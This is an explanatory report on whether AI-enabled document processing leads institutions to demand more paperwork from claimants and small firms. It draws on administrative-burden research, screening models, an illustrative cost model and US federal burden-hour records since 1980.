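# How AI-enabled data processing shifts administrative burden onto individuals and small firms

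## Administrative burden and the question of who does the paperwork

If staff at an office that decides disability claims have to read every page themselves, they can manage perhaps ten pages of medical records per claim. With software that reads documents, the same staff can cover a thousand. Someone has to find, copy and send the other 990 pages, usually the claimant, a relative or a clinic, working unpaid.

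It is unclear whether government agencies, insurers and large companies ask for more paperwork when it becomes easier to process. They could also plausibly ask for less, since an office that can process records easily can look up facts itself.

An information request is anything an institution requires someone to supply, such as an answer, a document or a regular report, and the respondent is the person or firm that must supply it. Processing cost is what the institution spends to read, check and use one item, and respondent cost is what the respondent spends to find, prepare and send it. AI cuts processing cost but, at least at first, leaves respondent cost roughly unchanged. If the institution then requests more because each item costs less to process, the increase is a rebound. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) proposes that machine evaluation in general can have this effect, under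 conditions that economic models of information demand describe more fully.

Most research on the respondent's side uses the term administrative burden for the costs a person or firm bears in dealing with an institution's procedures. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides these costs into three parts. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a programme exists and whether one qualifies, as when a parent spends an evening working out whether her wages are too high for a tax credit. Compliance costs are the time and money spent on forms, records and proofs, such as the time the same parent spends hunting for three months of payslips. Psychological costs are the stress, stigma and loss of autonomy of the process, such as her discomfort at telling a stranger who else lives in her home and what they earn.

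Learning, compliance and psychological costs can all keep people away from help they qualify for. In surveys compiled by Moynihan and colleagues, 43% of people eligible for the US tax credit for low-paid workers did not know about it, and 40% of people who stayed out of the food stamp programme cited the paperwork. The evidence is strongest for compliance costs and thinnest for psychological ones, partly because the two are hard to separate in practice. AI document processing most directly affects compliance costs, but every new request also gives the respondent something new to understand and worry about.

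Moynihan and colleagues accept that administrative burden can serve a purpose. A programme for the poor has to distinguish them from everybody else, which requires proof. But requiring proof also lowers take-up, the share of eligible people who receive a benefit. In the figures they cite, take-up was close to 100% for Social Security pensions, but between 40% and 60% for the income supplement for poor people who are old or disabled.

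Their account also treats burden as something that can shift from one party to another. Wisconsin needed to know whether applicants for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities, could get insurance through an employer. For a time, the state required working applicants to document that they could not. Later, officials checked this themselves using a private database.

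The terms red tape, sludge and ordeal overlap with administrative burden. Bozeman's 1993 definition of red tape, quoted by the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2022), covers only rules that take effort to follow and have "no efficacy for the rules' functional object", so a rule that achieves its purpose is not red tape, even if it requires a long form. *Sludge Audits* (Sunstein, 2020) uses "sludge" for "excessive or unjustified frictions" in public and private life. *Measuring Administrative Friction* (Atzori, 2025) gives the example of an office that requires people to bring paper documents in person when an upload would do. An ordeal is a hassle that serves as a filter, on the theory that people who do not really need the help will not bother.

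At least one large case counts against the theory behind ordeals. Moynihan's *Is economics changing its mind about administrative burdens?* cites work by Deshpande and Li showing that the closing of Social Security field offices cut access most for people with severe disabilities and little education. Burden is the easiest of the four terms to measure without taking sides, because it doesn't require deciding first whether the request was justified.

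### What happens to a document

An ordinary document system works in stages. In *Document extraction to accelerate application processing* (2025), the Public Benefits Studio, a technology team in the US General Services Administration, describes a prototype that covers the early stages. The studio built it between October 2024 and May 2025 for staff who handle benefit applications.

An applicant first uploads a PDF or a phone photo, sometimes of a crumpled page. The software then classifies the page as a wage statement, a record of other income or a military discharge paper. The prototype did this by looking for keywords and their position on the page, and it correctly classified 100% of one type of income form and 99% of wage statements. Next, the software extracts particular fields, such as a name or a year's wages, into boxes beside the image. A member of staff corrects the boxes and exports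 the result.

The prototype stopped there, but a fuller system also does data matching, which means comparing records from different sources to confirm a claim or find a discrepancy. For instance, it can compare the wages on a payslip with third-party data, which is information about the applicant that comes from someone else, in this case the employer's report to the tax office. If the two agree, the office handling the application may need nothing further, and in a well-designed process it would not have asked for the payslip at all. If they disagree, or a field is blank, the software flags the case.

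The US Social Security Administration uses language software at several points in handling disability claims. Its IMAGEN tool turns the text of applicants' health records into data so that the officials who decide claims can find the relevant passages, according to ACT-IAC's *Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation (IMAGEN)*. Another tool, Insight, alerts officials to possible quality problems in a decision before the case moves on (SSA, 2024).

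After a case is flagged, the office may send a letter asking for more information, which shifts work to the respondent. Producing the letter from a template takes the office almost no time, while answering it may take the respondent a morning on the phone to a former employer. If the answer is missing or late, the office may refuse or end the benefit without finding the person ineligible, which is called a procedural denial.

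Offices have scanned documents for decades, but language models have changed how software extracts information from them. Older systems used optical character recognition (OCR) to turn an image of text into characters, then applied hand-written rules or a template that located each field by its position on the page. OCR errors carried through to every later step. Newer vision-language models process the page image directly, which reduces that problem (*Invoice Information Extraction*, 2025).

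The larger change is in how well software handles unfamiliar layouts. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Gómez and Sánchez, 2026) compares a language model with an earlier statistical classifier on synthetic Spanish electricity bills. The classifier's precision, the share of extracted values that were correct, was 91.86% on layouts from its training data and 67.20% on a new one. Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, reached 95.24% on layouts unlike the three sample bills in its instructions. The two systems were tested on different new layouts, so the gap is approximate. *Visual Information Extraction from Documents via Classification-Guided Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that handled 16 kinds of certificate from real bidding files without a model trained for any of them. The method classifies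 each document first, then adjusts the instructions to its type.

For the rebound question, the ease of adding new document types probably matters more than the price per page. Older systems needed new rules or a new set of labelled examples for each type, which gave an office a reason to stick to a few standard forms. With a language model, adding a type can take little more than rewriting an instruction.

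The price per page is low too. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven systems on synthetic bank cheques. OCR with hand-written rules had an F1 score of 0.395. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of extracted values that were right with the share of values on the page that the system found. Commercial systems, most of them language models from 2025, scored between 0.86 and 0.93. At the study's prices, processing a thousand cheques with those language models would cost between $3 and $25, before set-up and human checking.

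Yet the best commercial system got all four fields right on only 45% of the cheques, mostly because of errors in the dates. An open model that the researchers trained on about 3,000 examples achieved 89%. Newer models have since outperformed these, but a misread date can still create a false discrepancy and lead to a letter to someone who did nothing wrong.

None of this software can start work until the documents arrive. Code for America's *The Future of Government Services in an AI-Powered World* lists payslips, identity papers, tax forms, leases and utility bills among the documents benefit applicants may need. Applicants have to gather these from different places, such as their own files, a landlord or a website. Raderman and Mansell's *Stuck in the fax age* reports that nearly half of the medical documents in US disability claims are still sent by mail or fax, and that initial claims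 that depend on those methods take over a month longer on average. Respondents still mostly find and send documents themselves, though they may eventually hand some of this work to AI agents, a prospect that *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) examines.

### Four ways a request can grow

An institution can ask for more items per case, ask more often, ask more people, or demand stronger proof for each item. Wisconsin's Medicaid programme changed all four, mostly in the applicant's favour. It dropped its test of savings and property, so applicants no longer had to document them. It moved eligibility reviews from every six months to every twelve. It automatically renewed some groups that were unlikely to lose eligibility, so they no longer had to reapply. It also told staff to accept many kinds of documentation.

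Each of these settings can also be changed to require more paperwork, and automated processing removes one reason not to do so. Reviewing cases every six months used to take an office twice as much staff time as reviewing them annually. An insurer that could afford to examine only a sample of claims can now examine all of them. AI review of treatment approvals in Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, has made this a practical possibility.

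The total time spent on paperwork is the number of people asked, multiplied by how often they are asked, how many documents each request requires and how long each document takes. The combined effect is easy to miss when each change looks small. If 10,000 people each send four documents once a year, at fifteen minutes a document, they spend 10,000 hours a year. If the office instead asks 15,000 people for six documents twice a year, with a standard of proof that takes twenty minutes a document to meet, they spend 60,000 hours. The total is six times as large, although no single factor more than doubled.

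### What a study has to show

To support the claim that AI-enabled processing shifts burden onto respondents, a study has to establish four things:

1. Processing capacity rose, so that the institution could in fact read, check and use more than before.
2. Information requests rose afterwards, in at least one of the four ways.
3. The new capacity caused the rise, and a new law, budget or political decision did not.
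4. Total respondent cost rose, across everyone who had to answer.

Announcing an AI system does not establish that capacity rose. Social Security Scotland's "AI document understanding" tool uses OCR to take information from PDF application forms. According to the agency's freedom of information response, *AI performance evaluation and system impact*, it had set no formal targets or benchmarks for judging the tool. The tool may well save time, but without a measurement nobody can say how much more the agency can read, or whether it has any spare capacity to fill.

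To show that an institution's requests rose, one has to count them before and after it adopted the software, and even a clear increase is weak evidence by itself that the software was the cause. Atzori describes a ratchet in administration, in which officials easily add procedures but rarely remove them. Whoever removes a check takes the blame if something goes wrong, while the burden of keeping it is spread thinly across many people. Paperwork that was already growing before the software was adopted would probably have kept growing without it.

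Cause is the hardest of the four to establish. *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation* (Herd, Hoynes and colleagues, 2023) traces burdens to laws, organisational rules and everyday practice, and a new computer system often arrives together with changes in all of these. Politicians may also prefer the cause to be unclear. Moynihan and colleagues argue that opponents of a programme can add requirements instead of cutting it openly, and present them as technical fixes, in which case the technology is more an excuse than a cause.

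The same paper describes a measurement problem. When a state abolishes its limit on savings, the paperwork about savings disappears too, and researchers tend to attribute the whole rise in enrolment to the looser rule. A study of AI could make the opposite mistake and attribute the effects of a stricter law to the software. The best comparison would be between offices that work under the same law but receive the software at different dates. Even this would miss cases in which legislators wrote a demanding law because they knew that an agency could now handle the data. In those cases, the effects result from both the law and the technology.

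Official estimates of what AI can save often leave out total respondent cost. Straub, Hashem and colleagues estimate in *AI for bureaucratic productivity* that UK central government handles about a billion transactions with the public each year, of which 143 million are complex and repetitive, and that 84% of the complex ones are highly automatable. Saving one minute on each complex transaction would free about 1,200 person-years of government work. If the same reform took each applicant one extra minute, the public would lose as much time as the government gained, but the estimate would still show a saving.

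The public spends a lot of time on administration, but that time is poorly measured. Webb's *Using administrative burden to assess new feature ideas*, written for the UK government's AI team, repeats an estimate that people in Britain spend 15 billion hours a year on personal administration. That would be around five hours a week for every adult, which seems high, and it presumably includes much work that no institution requested.

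More requests do not necessarily mean a greater total burden. Taking a photo with a phone requires less effort than going to a photocopier, and GSA's Public Benefits Studio found that flexible uploads had shifted work onto staff, who had to decipher the pictures. Measuring the burden therefore requires counting time and money, not just documents. The money includes fees for accountants and other intermediaries, which the institution that caused them does not see. The measure also has to include people who gave up. A claimant who stops after the second letter spends fewer hours than one who persists, so if only hours were counted, the loss of the benefit would look like a reduction in burden.

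## Economic models of how much information an institution asks for

Counting documents and hours can show that a burden grew, but not why an office asks for as many documents as it does. Without an explanation, it is hard to predict how that number will change when AI makes documents easier to process. Economists and organisation theorists have several explanations, which differ on both the direction and the size of the effect.

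### A small model with invented numbers

The following model is only an illustration, and none of its numbers come from data. Suppose an institution decides how many items, n, to require from each respondent. It picks the n that maximises

b ln(n) − cn − λkn

The term b ln(n) is the value of the information to the institution. The logarithm makes each further item worth less than the one before, since an official learns more from the second payslip than from the twelfth. A larger b means the information is worth more overall. Each item costs the institution c to process and the respondent k to provide. The weight the institution gives to respondents' costs compared with its own is λ (lambda). If λ = 1, the institution counts an hour of a claimant's time as much as an hour of staff time, and if λ = 0, it ignores the claimant's time.

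The institution adds items until the next one is worth no more than it costs. The nth item is worth about b/n, and by the institution's own reckoning it costs c + λk. Setting the two equal gives

n = b/(c + λk)

If b = 120, c = $8, k = $20 and λ = 0.1, each item costs the institution $8 to process. The institution also counts a tenth of the respondent's $20 cost, or $2, for a total of $10 per item. So it asks for 120/10 = 12 items, which cost the respondent 12 × $20 = $240.

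Now suppose AI cuts the processing cost to $1 an item. The cost the institution counts falls from $10 an item to $3, so it asks for 40 items and the respondent's cost rises to $800. The institution's processing bill falls from $96 to $40, and the extra information is worth about $144 to it. The institution gains roughly $200 overall, while the respondent loses $560.

| Case | c | k | λ | Items used | Cost to the respondent |
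|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 8 | 20 | 0.1 | 12 | 240 |
| Institution has AI | 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 40 | 800 |
| Respondents have AI too | 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 80 | 400 |
| Full weight on respondents, before AI | 8 | 20 | 1 | about 4.3 | about 86 |
| Full weight on respondents, institution has AI | 1 | 20 | 1 | about 5.7 | about 114 |
| Institution has AI, and existing records supply 30 items | 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 40 | 200 |

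If respondents get their own AI and their cost per item, k, falls to $5, the institution asks for 80 items. Respondents then pay $400, half of what they would have paid without their own AI but still well above the original $240. Tax software and complex tax law may be a real example of this pattern.

The effect of AI depends heavily on λ, the weight an institution gives to respondents' costs. An institution that counts those costs in full asks for very little to begin with, and AI raises the respondent's cost only from about $86 to $114. Processing accounted for $8 of the $28 it counted per item, so making processing nearly free doesn't reduce that total much. At λ = 0.1, processing accounted for $8 of the $10, so AI removes most of the cost the institution counts. Competition presumably affects λ, because a company whose customers can leave has more reason than a tax office to care about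 the length of its forms.

The final row of the table has the same cheap processing and low λ, but the respondent ends up better off than at the start. The institution still uses 40 items, because the last few have to come from the respondent and are still worth their cost. But 30 of the 40 come from existing records, so the respondent supplies only ten. Offices that reuse records in practice are therefore an important test of the argument.

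How much the request grows depends on how fast the value of each additional item is assumed to fall. In the formula above, that value is inversely proportional to the number of items already requested. If it were inversely proportional to the square of that number, and the institution still started at 12 items, cheap processing would raise the request to about 22 items instead of 40, and the respondent's cost would rise to about $440. The institution can also run out of useful documents to request. If a law fixes the list at 12 items, the request does not grow, so the respondent still pays $240 and the institution keeps the whole saving.

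The model also leaves out fixed costs. A small firm may spend more on working out how to answer a new kind of request than on any single item in it, so multiplying k by n understates the request's cost to the firm.

### Screening that drives applicants away

If λ is zero and processing is almost free, the formula gives an almost unlimited number of items. Real offices ask for far fewer, partly because people give up applying. *Transfer Program Complexity and the Take Up of Social Benefits* (Kleven and Kopczuk, 2008; journal version 2011) includes this effect in a model of welfare programmes.

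In their model, officials can't observe how poor an applicant is. They can only run tests, such as an interview, a supporting document or a medical panel's opinion, and each test gives a noisy reading. Averaging the readings reduces the error, so the average of four has half the typical error of one. The office pays the benefit if the average falls below a cut-off. But every test requires the applicant to spend time or money before knowing the outcome.

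Applying is therefore a gamble. If people are neutral about risk, they apply only when the chance of success multiplied by the benefit is greater than the cost of applying. If the benefit is $1,000 and applying costs $300, an applicant needs a better than 30% chance of success. If the office adds tests that raise the cost to $500, the applicant needs a better than 50% chance.

Kleven and Kopczuk count three kinds of mistake: eligible people who never apply, eligible people whom the office refuses (rejection errors), and ineligible people who receive the benefit (award errors). Earlier theory had mostly dealt with award errors. These mistakes seem to be common. For US disability insurance, the paper cites an award error rate of about 20% and a rejection error rate of about 60%, both estimates.

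More intensive screening reduces wrongful awards, mainly by discouraging people with weak claims from applying. It also makes the office less likely to refuse an eligible person who applies. But some eligible people also have a low chance of approval. Someone who speaks the language poorly, or who doesn't understand what the office wants, can be as poor as other applicants and still face a very uncertain result. As applying becomes more burdensome, these people drop out along with the ineligible ones.

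The government in the model wants to pay a minimum benefit to as many truly poor people as it can within a fixed budget. It gives no weight to the time applicants spend, which is λ = 0 in the terms used above. Kleven and Kopczuk defend this goal as a description of how politicians argue about poverty, not as a recommendation. Under this goal, every non-universal programme is complex. Often the best policy combines an eligibility rule loose enough to include people who are not especially poor with an application process that discourages them from applying. In the main simulations, applying costs between 35% and 65% of the benefit. In one worked case, nobody applies without at least a 74% chance of success.

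So incomplete take-up can result from a policy that works as its designers intended, at least if they care only about who gets paid. This makes the rebound more plausible, because an office with better screening tools could add tests that drive eligible people away without being careless or hostile.

The effect of AI in this model is less clear because Kleven and Kopczuk leave out the office's processing costs. Their brief discussion of these costs at the end suggests two opposing effects. If each extra test costs the office money, it will run fewer of them, so cheaper processing should lead to more tests. But if each extra application costs the office money, it has a reason to use hassle to keep numbers down, and that reason disappears once software can handle any number of applications.

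Kleven and Kopczuk simulate a change in what each test costs the applicant, which is close to simulating what happens when applicants get AI. When tests cost applicants less, the government screens so much harder that the total cost of applying rises as a share of the benefit. This contradicts the small model, in which respondents' tools cut their cost from $800 to $400. The results probably differ because requests are limited by different things in the two models. In the small model, the institution stops asking when further items are worth little to it. In Kleven and Kopczuk's model, the cost of applying helps sort applicants, so if a tool removes that cost, the office has to restore some of it.

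Data matching would enter their model differently. If records from employers halved the noise in each reading, the office could reach the same accuracy with a quarter of the tests. It could drop the other three quarters or keep them for the extra accuracy. The formula does not determine which it would do. A government with λ = 0 has no reason to drop the tests for the applicants' sake, but it does have a reason if too many eligible people are not applying.

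### When hassle is the point

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, argue that hassle can improve a programme even when, unlike a test, the procedure itself produces no information. Suppose a benefit is worth 100 units of wellbeing to one person and 10 to another, and a tedious application procedure reduces each applicant's wellbeing by 11 units. The first person still gains 89 units by applying, but the second would lose 1 and is put off. The office can then tell who needs the benefit more from who applies, without assessing any information about them.

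A restriction of this kind can even leave recipients better off. In another of their examples, a government wants to help a low-wage worker but can't observe wages, so a high-wage worker might work less and pose as poor. The largest transfer that doesn't tempt him to do this is 1.25 units. If the rules also keep recipients' earnings below what the low-wage worker would choose, posing becomes less attractive and the transfer can rise to 1.575 units, which more than compensates the low-wage worker for the restriction. This depends on the government raising the transfer, so an agency that adds forms without raising the benefit burdens recipients without compensating them.

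The argument also depends on the hassle burdening impostors substantially more than the people the programme is for, which it may not. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* that an hour of waiting costs a rich person more money but may still hurt a poor person more. They ran a field experiment in 400 Indonesian villages, using a cash programme for poor families. Enrollees were poorer where people had to apply than where the government screened households automatically, as the theory predicts. But lengthening the trip to the application site reduced applications without further improving the targeting.

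Evidence from the United States is mixed. When food stamp outreach offered people information and help with applying, it drew in people who were healthier and qualified for smaller benefits than the average enrollee, which suggests the ordinary process had been deterring the less needy. *Screening Out the Needy* found the reverse for the programme's work requirements, which the government suspended after the 2008 recession and which returned at different times in different places. In data from five states, the requirements cut participation by 7%, did not increase work, and fell disproportionately on people with low incomes. The comparison is loose because a work requirement involves more than paperwork.

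The timing of the hassle may explain why some of these findings differ. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* reports that an automated system screened out less needy people at entry and needier people at exit. If that holds elsewhere, it matters a good deal for AI, because cheap processing makes it especially easy to check existing recipients more often. A person who is coping badly may manage one application with help from a relative but miss a later renewal letter.

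An ordeal can target well without being worthwhile. In the example with 100 and 10 units, every successful applicant still loses 11 units.

λ is negative for an institution that wants hassle for its own sake. With λ = −0.1 and the other starting values unchanged, it asks for 20 items instead of 12. If processing cost then falls to $1, the formula breaks down, because every extra item looks like a gain and the only limit is the point at which everyone has given up. An insurer that saves money whenever a claimant abandons a claim could in principle be in this position, though regulators and the fear of losing customers push it to ask for less.

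Ordeals also stop sorting people if software can complete them. If an AI agent fills in the form, the procedure's burden might fall from 11 units to 1, and the person with only 10 units to gain will then apply. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, examine a related problem in hiring. In their model, an employer can observe qualifications and work history but has to infer other qualities from material that applicants can polish, some better than others. As that skill varies more among otherwise similar applicants, the socially best rule moves towards ignoring the polished material and choosing on the observable record alone. They also describe a simple compromise that admits people with strong records directly and lets some of the others make their case in a report.

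In benefits or insurance, this would mean that an office asks applicants for less information, or at least relies on it less. In the small model, b would fall. If AI cut k to $5 but also made each item half as informative, lowering b to 60, the institution would ask for 40 items and respondents would pay $200, slightly less than before anyone had AI. But Qian and Yu's best rule counts applicants' costs in full, and an employer or agency with a lower λ might behave quite differently.

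### Information that nobody uses

All of these models assume that institutions ask for information because it helps them decide something or because asking puts people off. Feldman and March (1981), in *Information in organizations as signal and symbol*, doubted that organisations behave this way. In their account, organisations regularly gather more information than they use and then ask for still more. Their summary includes the line "They ask for reports and do not read them" (quoted in Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations*, 2012).

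Organisations collect so much information partly for mundane reasons. The people who collect it are often not the people who use it, so they have little reason to ask for less. In the small model, a department that collects information for others would have its own b and would ignore most of c. Organisations also collect a lot of information for monitoring, most of which matters only if something goes wrong. When those who supply information have a stake in the outcome, decision-makers learn to distrust it and want more to check it against.

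Avoiding blame is probably the most relevant reason here. Decision-makers know that some of their choices will look wrong later, and that someone will then ask what they knew at the time. A thick file protects them even if nobody opened it. This resembles the ratchet Atzori describes, in which officials who remove a check are blamed for what follows.

Feldman and March's main explanation is that decision-makers ask for information to show that they decide things properly. Organisations value reasoned choice, and commissioning reports and requiring evidence are ways to demonstrate it. Gathering a large volume of information signals competence, whether or not the content is relevant.

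It is unclear how AI processing affects this kind of demand. If nobody was reading the documents, the effort of reading them wasn't limiting the requests, so software that reads them should make no difference. This kind of paperwork burden would have grown long before AI. But AI may change what counts as being careful. In 2015, an official could say that nobody had time to go through a thousand pages of records. That excuse is weaker when software can do it in minutes, so a cautious manager may start asking for the thousand pages. This second possibility is conjecture, and Feldman and March did not discuss it.

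Other organisations prefer to forgo information. *Ignorant Decision Making and Educated Inertia* formally models this as a result of internal political conflict, because what people learn affects which goals they pursue. An agency whose leaders and staff disagree about a programme might therefore not collect information even when it is cheap.

### Rebound in machine evaluation

*Rebound* is a term from energy economics. When engines use less fuel, driving gets cheaper and people drive more, which cancels part of the saving. Economists measure rebound as the percentage of the expected saving that is lost. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites a simulation in which energy efficiency improves by 5% but energy use falls by only 3.5% in the short run, a rebound of 30%. If rebound exceeds 100%, energy use rises, which economists call backfire.

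With paperwork, the institution gets the saving from cheaper processing, while respondents do the extra work. In the small model, cheaper processing would have saved the institution $84 per respondent if it had kept to 12 items. It actually saves $56, a modest rebound of 33%, but the respondent's cost more than triples. Because the respondent's work got no cheaper, there is no saving to offset the extra items, and even a tiny rebound leaves the respondent worse off. An institution that looked only at its own budget could find that the software had paid for itself and see no sign of the added cost to respondents.

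*Judgement in the Age of Jev* applies the idea of rebound to machine evaluation, meaning any check of a case or document against a criterion. TypeSafe AI sells Jev, a model for quick, structured decisions, and named it after William Stanley Jevons, the nineteenth-century economist associated with the idea that efficiency can increase consumption. A firm that used to check a tenth of its transactions could check all of them, and a proposal that once had to meet three criteria might have to meet twenty. Checks could also happen at every stage of a process instead of only at the end. The paper offers this as a hypothesis for others to test and contains no measurements of its own.

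It also names conditions under which little or no rebound would occur:

- The organisation may not want many more checks than it already makes.
- Extra checks may add little of value.
- The costs of integrating the software and reviewing its output may outweigh the saving on each check.
- Legal or professional rules may limit automation.
- People may not trust the evaluator enough to rely on it.

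The condition about integration and review deserves more attention than the price of AI usually gets. In the small model, c must include all the work of using an item, including setting criteria, fixing errors and handling exceptions. If software reads a page for a fraction of a cent but an official still spends two minutes on every mismatch, c may hardly have fallen. Extra checks may also add little in some cases. In a test that the paper cites, nine leading language models acting as judges gave about as much information as two independent votes, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

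More evaluation can lead an institution to make more requests, even when its standard list of documents stays the same. Suppose an insurer samples 1,000 of its 10,000 claims and queries 5% of those. It sends 50 letters, each containing a new request that appears on no form. If it checks all 10,000 claims and queries 5%, it sends 500. Even if better software halved the share it queried, it would still send 250. More evaluation does not always lead to more requests, because an institution can run many checks on data it already holds.

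### Predictions that evidence could tell apart

If processing costs limited how much information offices requested, offices should ask for more after they adopt software that lets them read more. This increase should occur mainly where staff or managers can decide what to ask for. Offices that follow a list set by statute should not ask for more until the statute changes. The increase should also be larger where reading used to be expensive and where respondents have little influence over the institution. If a new law or budget caused the increase instead, offices subject to the same change should show the same increase with or without the software.

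If institutions request information for its symbolic value, requests should grow after scandals, audits and lawsuits, and depend little on when the software arrived. Another test is whether the extra documents ever change a decision. Kleven and Kopczuk's model predicts lower take-up and fewer wrongful awards, while purely symbolic paperwork would lower take-up without changing accuracy.

Offices that can already get an answer from an employer or a tax authority are the best place to test whether institutions question applicants because they need the information or because they want the hassle that answering creates. An office that wanted the information should stop asking applicants for it. One that keeps asking may be relying on the hassle or may not trust the other source, so the comparison has to account for how reliable the records are.

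The accounts differ most over what happens when respondents get AI. In the small model, requests get longer, but respondents' total cost is lower than it would be without their tools. In Kleven and Kopczuk's simulation, requests get so much longer that the total cost rises as a share of the benefit. Qian and Yu's result suggests that institutions would rely less on what applicants submit. A study can distinguish these accounts only if it separately records when respondents and the institution began using AI, and the two periods often overlap.

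A study's findings also depend on what it counts. If an office uses AI mainly to match records, it will examine more information but request less from people. A study that counted the data in the office's files would then appear to find a rebound, even though a count of the letters it sent would show a decrease.

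## Long-run records of paperwork as offices went digital

In the early 1980s the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, studied how federal agencies collected data. In each case, it found that sending the data on tape or disk, or over a telecommunications link, would significantly reduce paperwork (GAO 1983). Agencies did go digital, but the government's estimate of the paperwork it imposes has risen from about 1.5 billion hours a year in 1980 to 11.4 billion in 2026.

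Much of this large rebound comes from changes in how agencies estimate the hours, and new laws account for a good part of the rest.

### Counting the public's time

US officials first tried to limit paperwork by counting forms. In the mid-1970s President Ford ordered a 10% cut in the number of reports. According to *Taming the Paperwork Tiger* (Neustadt, 1981), agencies merged two or three reports into one, so the number of reports fell while the work increased. The Commission on Federal Paperwork, which Congress created in 1975, proposed hundreds of specific cuts in its report two years later. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews agencies' forms, then switched from counting forms to counting hours.

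Neustadt, who had worked on the reform in the Carter White House, argues that excess paperwork arises because respondents bear most of the burden of collecting information, so agencies "are wont to collect more than they really need". Agencies have little reason to count the public's time, which in the small model means a λ close to zero. He was defending his own administration's programme, and he offers examples rather than measurements. When agencies first had to list all their forms for OMB, they found 188 million hours of work that they had never reported. The Agriculture Department decided to ask schools for data on lunch recipients once a year instead of every month, which saved the schools about 9 million hours.

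The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 strengthened OMB's control over forms and extended it to tax forms, which an earlier law had exempted. An agency that wants to ask ten or more people the same questions must estimate how long answering will take and get OMB's approval, which lasts up to three years. If two agencies want similar data, OMB can tell one of them to collect it for both.

To calculate burden hours, an agency multiplies the average time a response takes by the number of respondents and by how often each must respond. For example, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) expects 45 million people to file a new form for children's savings accounts in 2026, at about an hour and a half each, which adds roughly 65 million hours. Under the definition quoted in OMB's *Information Collection Budget of the United States Government 2018-2021* (2023), the time is supposed to cover everything the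 request involves, including reading the instructions, searching for records and checking the answers.

These are estimates by the agency that wants the information, and they can be badly wrong. OMB's *Information Collection Budget of the United States Government 2014* (2014) describes a form for investment companies that pass on tax credits from certain bonds. The IRS first assumed that 101,630,369 respondents would spend eight hours each on it, then corrected this to 212 respondents spending 20 minutes each. The mistake had added about 828 million hours to the government's database, 8% of all federal paperwork hours, for a form that takes about 70 hours a year in total.

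The count also leaves out some paperwork. According to OMB's *Information Collection Budget of the United States Government 2018* (2020), the Act covers "identical questions" put to ten or more people, so the count would probably exclude a letter asking one claimant about a gap in her payslips. It would also exclude a private insurer's demand for medical records. If AI mainly leads institutions to send more queries about individual cases, recorded burden hours could stay flat while people's work increased.

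### Totals since 1980

GAO's *Paperwork Reduction* (1993) gives totals for the first twelve years. Later totals come from Rezendes's testimony to Congress, *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2003), and from OMB's annual accounts, including *Tackling the Time Tax* (2024). The 2026 figure comes from Brady's *The Hidden Cost of the Tax Code* (2026), which used the government's database and was written for a taxpayers' advocacy group. The tax share covers the whole Treasury, except in 2002 and 2026, when it covers only the IRS.

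| Year | Burden hours (billions) | Tax share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1.5 | about half | GAO; Neustadt |
| 1987 | 1.8 | 47% | GAO |
| 1992 | 6.6 | 87% | GAO |
| 2002 | 8.2 | 81% | Rezendes |
| 2013 | 9.5 | 74% | OMB |
| 2017 | 11.5 | 71% | OMB |
| 2020 | 11.6 | 70% | OMB |
| 2023 | 10.5 | 63% | OMB |
| 2026 | 11.4 | 61% | Brady |

Reported burden hours reached a record 12.1 billion at some point after the 2023 count, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank that favours less regulation. Some growth is expected because there are more people to fill in forms. But the US population grew by about 30% between 1992 and 2023, while burden hours grew by 59%, so reported hours per person rose by just over a fifth.

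The jump between 1987 and 1992 mostly reflects a change in measurement. GAO traced 3.4 billion of the 4.8 billion extra hours, or 72%, to a single reassessment in 1989, when the Treasury decided that its forms took much longer than it had assumed. This raised the estimate without adding any work. New collections added about 300 million hours, slightly less than the total removed when old ones expired or ended. Population growth and changes to existing forms added another 1.5 billion. GAO did not separate these two causes, so the 1.5 billion could include some rebound.

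The official total of paperwork hours can also fall while people keep doing the work. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled in *Dole v. Steelworkers* that some information requirements did not need OMB's approval. By the end of 1991, five agencies had removed 138 million hours from the total, though the requirements remained in force.

OMB sorted the changes in paperwork hours from 2004 to 2013 by cause. New laws added about 1.5 billion hours, and agencies' own decisions, such as adding questions to a survey, added 88 million. Re-estimates subtracted 134 million hours, and lapsed approvals subtracted 41 million.

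The largest recent fall was also an artefact. The total dropped from 11.6 billion hours in 2020 to 10.0 billion in 2021 after the Treasury re-estimated the time that businesses spend on their tax returns. Paperwork requirements grew that year, as agencies' decisions and new laws added about 350 million hours.

### What the totals imply about rebound

OMB has no category for hours added because data became cheaper to process. But if an agency asked for more information because it could now process more, that would be its own decision, so the extra hours should fall under agency discretion. On that reading, the 88 million hours are evidence against a large rebound, since they amount to roughly 1% of the total, over a decade in which agencies became much better at storing and processing data.

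Agencies' own decisions mattered more in the next few years for which OMB gives figures, 2018 to 2021. They added a net total of about 400 million hours of paperwork, while new laws added about 60 million. But the largest part of the agencies' increase came in 2021, and OMB attributes that year's main increases to policies responding to COVID-19.

There are at least two reasons to be cautious about this. First, if legislators write more demanding laws because agencies can handle the data, the rebound in paperwork shows up under new laws. Second, legal requirements are hard to separate from agency discretion. The IRS blamed Congress for most of its paperwork, but GAO's *Paperwork Reduction Act* (1998) notes that even when a statute requires action, the agency may be able to choose whether to use a form and how often to require it.

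Paperwork grew alongside electronic filing in the late 1990s. Congress strengthened the Paperwork Reduction Act in 1995, and OMB told agencies to cut burden hours by 25% within three years. Agencies other than the IRS reported a cut of nearly 21%. At the IRS, filing by telephone saved an estimated 3.7 million hours on the simplest individual return and 14 million on an employers' return. Requiring bulk filers of another form to use magnetic media saved 21 million.

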